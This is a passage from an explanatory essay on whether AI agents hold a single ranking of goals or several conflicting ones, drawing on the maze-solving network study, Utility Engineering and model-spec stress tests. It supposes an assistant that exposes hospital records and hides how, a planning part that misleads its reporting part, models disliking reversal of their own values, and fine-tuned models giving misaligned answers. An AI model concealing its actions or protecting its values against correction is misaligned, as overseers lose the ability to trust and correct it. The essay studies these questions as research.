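Parts trained on different rewards can have conflicting goals. A hiker may know that a footbridge is safe and still be too frightened to cross it. Such a division could be useful in an AI system. Suppose one part of the hospital assistant plans repairs and a separate part, rewarded only for honesty, writes its messages. The assistant might expose the records and then truthfully report that it had done so. If the repair reward had trained both parts, the assistant might have used its messages to help finish the repair, including by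 hiding how it was done. The arrangement can be stable, just as a person can use a chess program without wanting it to share their goals. It can also break down if the planning part learns to mislead the part that writes the messages.

The accounts lead to different forecasts for the hospital case, and each suggests a test:

| Account | What decides the case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange rate | Hours saved against records exposed | Keep the stakes fixed and change the setting: the choice stays the same |
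| Tendencies tied to situations | Which training examples the case resembles | Keep the stakes fixed and change the cues: the choice can change |
| Committee with vetoes | Whether the records are already exposed | Offer the swap in both directions: the agent refuses both |
| Bargaining goals | Earlier concessions and each goal's influence | Present several conflicts in a row: one outcome affects the next |
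| Parts with different rewards | Which part controls the action and which the report | Compare what the agent does with what it reports |

### Cheese or corner

The clearest evidence of two goals in one agent comes from a network trained on a single reward. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network had 3.5 million parameters and took a small colour image of the maze as input. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the run. Throughout training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five area at the top right, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned nearly the same reward.

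In testing, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. The network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went toward the top right corner instead. In a few mazes it did neither. Mini and colleagues recorded what the network did in about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate.

The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three features of the maze was right 82.4 per cent of the time, which is more than a third fewer errors. The features were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The greater any of these distances was, the less likely the network was to reach the cheese.

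The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the most interesting feature, because the network can't walk through walls and an efficient planner would use only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the tendency to seek it, as shard theory would predict. The evidence for this feature is thin, though. Dropping it lowered the accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, and in four of 13 networks trained with different areas for the cheese, the feature's effect was zero or slightly reversed.

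The variety of cheese positions in training also mattered. Two networks had trained with the cheese always in the corner square or within a two-by-two block there, and neither pursued cheese outside the top-right area. The cheese-seeking tendency appeared in networks whose training gave at least some incentive to distinguish the cheese from the corner.

The choices alone don't show that the network has two goals, because a single formula could produce them. For example, a network could value the cheese at 10 minus the number of steps to it and the corner at a constant 4.5. It would go to the cheese from up to five steps away and to the corner otherwise. A network with a cheese tendency that fades with distance and a steady corner tendency would make the same choices.

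Mini and colleagues therefore examined the network's internal values and found that, about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly map onto the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced these channels' values with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases. It changed in only 11 per cent when the values came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values was often enough to send the network towards a location the researchers had picked, though this did not work for every location.

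The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and recorded the difference in its activity at that layer. Subtracting this difference while the network ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares in 100 test mazes. They calculated a second difference by opening a path to the extreme top right, and applying it made the network more likely to head there. In one example where they applied both changes, the network ignored the cheese and went further into the corner than it normally did. If a single internal variable had set the balance between cheese and corner, the two changes should have had the same effect.

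The changes didn't work in reverse. Adding the cheese difference did not make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese difference had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze image. The subtraction may therefore have stopped the network from detecting the cheese, rather than weakening its tendency to move toward cheese it detects.

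Even with these doubts, the maze network shows that an agent trained on a single reward can have divided tendencies. This only requires that two things occur together in training and separately later, so the number of rewards an agent was trained on is a poor measure of how many goals it has.

### Do language models have one ranking?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that favours a single preference. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked most questions ten times, swapped the order of the outcomes, and combined the answers into a probability for each pair.

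They then fitted a utility function. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the chance that the model prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. With equal averages the chance is 50 per cent. With a gap equal to the combined spread in the denominator, it is 84 per cent.

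This function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of random sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in 25 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings, but the ranking still failed to predict nearly 40 per cent of the answers.

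Different models' utilities became more similar as the models got larger, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. If so, the ranking may have been partly coherent before the models were trained on several rewards. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, before developers began combining ten or more specialist teachers in one student.

### What a good fit can hide

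The order of the options sometimes mattered more than their content. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no other answer. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into 50–50, and they found that the utility function then fits much better. But a utility function can't represent a bias toward the letter A, so removing that bias should improve the fit whatever the bias's cause. The better fit therefore doesn't show whether the model weighed the outcomes in hard cases and found them equal or simply ignored them.

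The method is also poorly suited to detecting a committee with vetoes. It describes two possible states of the world without telling the model which one it currently has, and it doesn't let the model refuse. A committee might answer at random, and the fitted function can match this by giving one outcome a wide spread. Suppose plain pepperoni pizza has an average utility of 0 with a spread of 0.5, pepperoni with olives has 1 with a spread of 0.5, and mushroom has 0.5 with a spread of 10. The formula then gives pepperoni with olives a 92 per cent chance of being chosen over plain pepperoni, but makes the choice between mushroom and either pepperoni pizza close to a coin toss. This matches the committee well, although the committee has no utility function.

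Larger models gave more decisive answers that depended less on the order of the options, so gaps of this kind can't be common among these 500 outcomes. Gaps could still exist where two trained principles conflict, since comparing a parrot with a child's life does little to test any set of values.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's preference rankings. The rankings stayed similar across seven languages, altered spelling and punctuation, different phrasings and different option labels. They also stayed similar when the question came after a long software-engineering problem. However, all these checks used the same kind of question, and a model may report the same preferences after reading code but act on different ones while writing it.

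One finding suggests that the form of the question matters. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny this preference if asked directly. They treat the choices as its real values and the denial as superficial. A proponent of shard theory could reply that the model has one tendency for comparing outcomes and another for talking about equality, and that neither is more real.

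The larger models also disliked descriptions of futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. We would expect this from Ngo's self-protecting goals, but also from a single utility function, because an agent usually gets less of what it values if its future self values something else. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

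### A sum that changes its mind

Another of their results shows how an agent can seem to have conflicting goals when it is only adding up values. They offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and various larger sums after 1 to 60 months. Its choices fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, in which each extra month of delay matters less than the one before. With a fixed discount factor, every month of delay would reduce the value by the same fraction.

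A weighted sum of exponential discount functions can produce a roughly hyperbolic discount curve. Suppose one part of an agent multiplies a reward's value by 0.8 for each month of delay, another part multiplies it by 0.99, and the agent averages the two. Offered $1,000 now or $1,500 in a year, the agent takes the $1,000 because it values the later payment at $716. If both payments are two years further away, it values the $1,000 at $395 and the $1,500 at $523, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. Two years later, it faces the first choice again and takes the $1,000.

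Neither part would ever switch, since the impatient part always takes the smaller sum and the patient part always waits. The combined agent applied one fixed formula throughout, though an observer might explain its broken plan as a struggle between a present self and a future self. The argument that adding rewards creates no surprises therefore holds only if both rewards shrink with delay at the same rate. Mazeika and colleagues compared only immediate payments with delayed ones, so their data can't show whether GPT-4o would reverse its choice in this way.

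### When written principles collide

Researchers can test what models do when their trained aims diverge by constructing cases where the models can't satisfy all of them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) applied this method to *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The study generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values and collected responses from twelve leading models.

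The models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly as in other scenarios. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* traces the problem to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to tell a good response from a mediocre one. It also found that model families consistently favoured different values, even when their developers had similar training objectives.

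This is consistent with the finding that larger models' utilities converge, because two models can agree on nearly all of 500 varied outcomes and still disagree in scenarios chosen to be difficult. Their fitted exchange rates between values might differ only slightly, but that difference would lead to opposite choices in a scenario near the point where the preferred option switches.

The numbers measure disagreement between models and violations of the specification, not conflict inside each model. Twelve models that each traded values off at a different but stable rate would constantly disagree with each other without any of them being inconsistent. High violation rates can also occur without internal conflict. If a specification requires both complete candour and complete discretion about the same fact, every possible answer violates it, even if the agent's preferences are perfectly settled.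 The consistent differences between model families are slight evidence of settled priorities, at least on average.

To test for conflict within a model, a researcher could present a single model with the same trade-off many times. For the hospital assistant, the researcher could gradually raise the number of exposed records until the model rejected the shortcut, then repeat this in chats, coding sessions and emails. If the model always switched at about six records, one exchange rate would describe its choices well. If it switched at two in chats and forty in coding sessions, the developer would need a separate forecast for each setting.

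### Telling two goals from one

Even different switching points don't prove that there are two goals. Suppose an agent in context $c$ chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$w_1(c)\,r_1(a)+w_2(c)\,r_2(a)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ measure how well the action serves each aim. One can read $w_1$ and $w_2$ as the strengths of two tendencies that the context activates. One can equally treat the whole expression as a single utility function that takes the context into account. The choices are identical, so no amount of behavioural data can decide between the two readings. If a utility function may depend on every detail of a situation, it can fit any behaviour at all, including the behaviour of an agent in constant conflict with itself.

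Whether an agent holds conflicting goals is testable only if we restrict what a single goal may depend on. We can reasonably let the weight given to each objective change with the stakes but not with irrelevant details. A coding assistant that protects data less strictly on a test server than on a live one may have a single sensible goal, because a leak from the test server does less damage. This explanation is harder to apply to the fine-tuned GPT-4o that gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them inside a Python template, because the template doesn't change the stakes. The misbehaviour that persisted in agentic tasks after chat training is a less clear case, because agentic tasks differ from chats in both stakes and format.

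Interventions inside a network can settle the narrower question of whether both aims are still present when the agent acts. For example, two thermostats might both turn on the heat below 68 degrees. One stores only that number, while the other estimates comfort and fuel cost every minute and compares them. Suppressing the fuel estimate in the second would return its threshold to 70, the setting for comfort alone, but the first has no fuel estimate to suppress. The two behave identically until the price of fuel changes, when only the second can adjust.

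The maze network resembles the second thermostat, because the researchers could alter its response to the cheese without removing its tendency to head for the corner. The evidence for language models is more indirect, because the neuron transplants by Tanwar and Atanasova pointed to a conflict in reward models, not in a policy. Researchers could run the corresponding experiment on a policy by suppressing its response to harm, checking that it could still *recognise* harm, and measuring whether its switching point moved by the same amount in chats and coding tasks.
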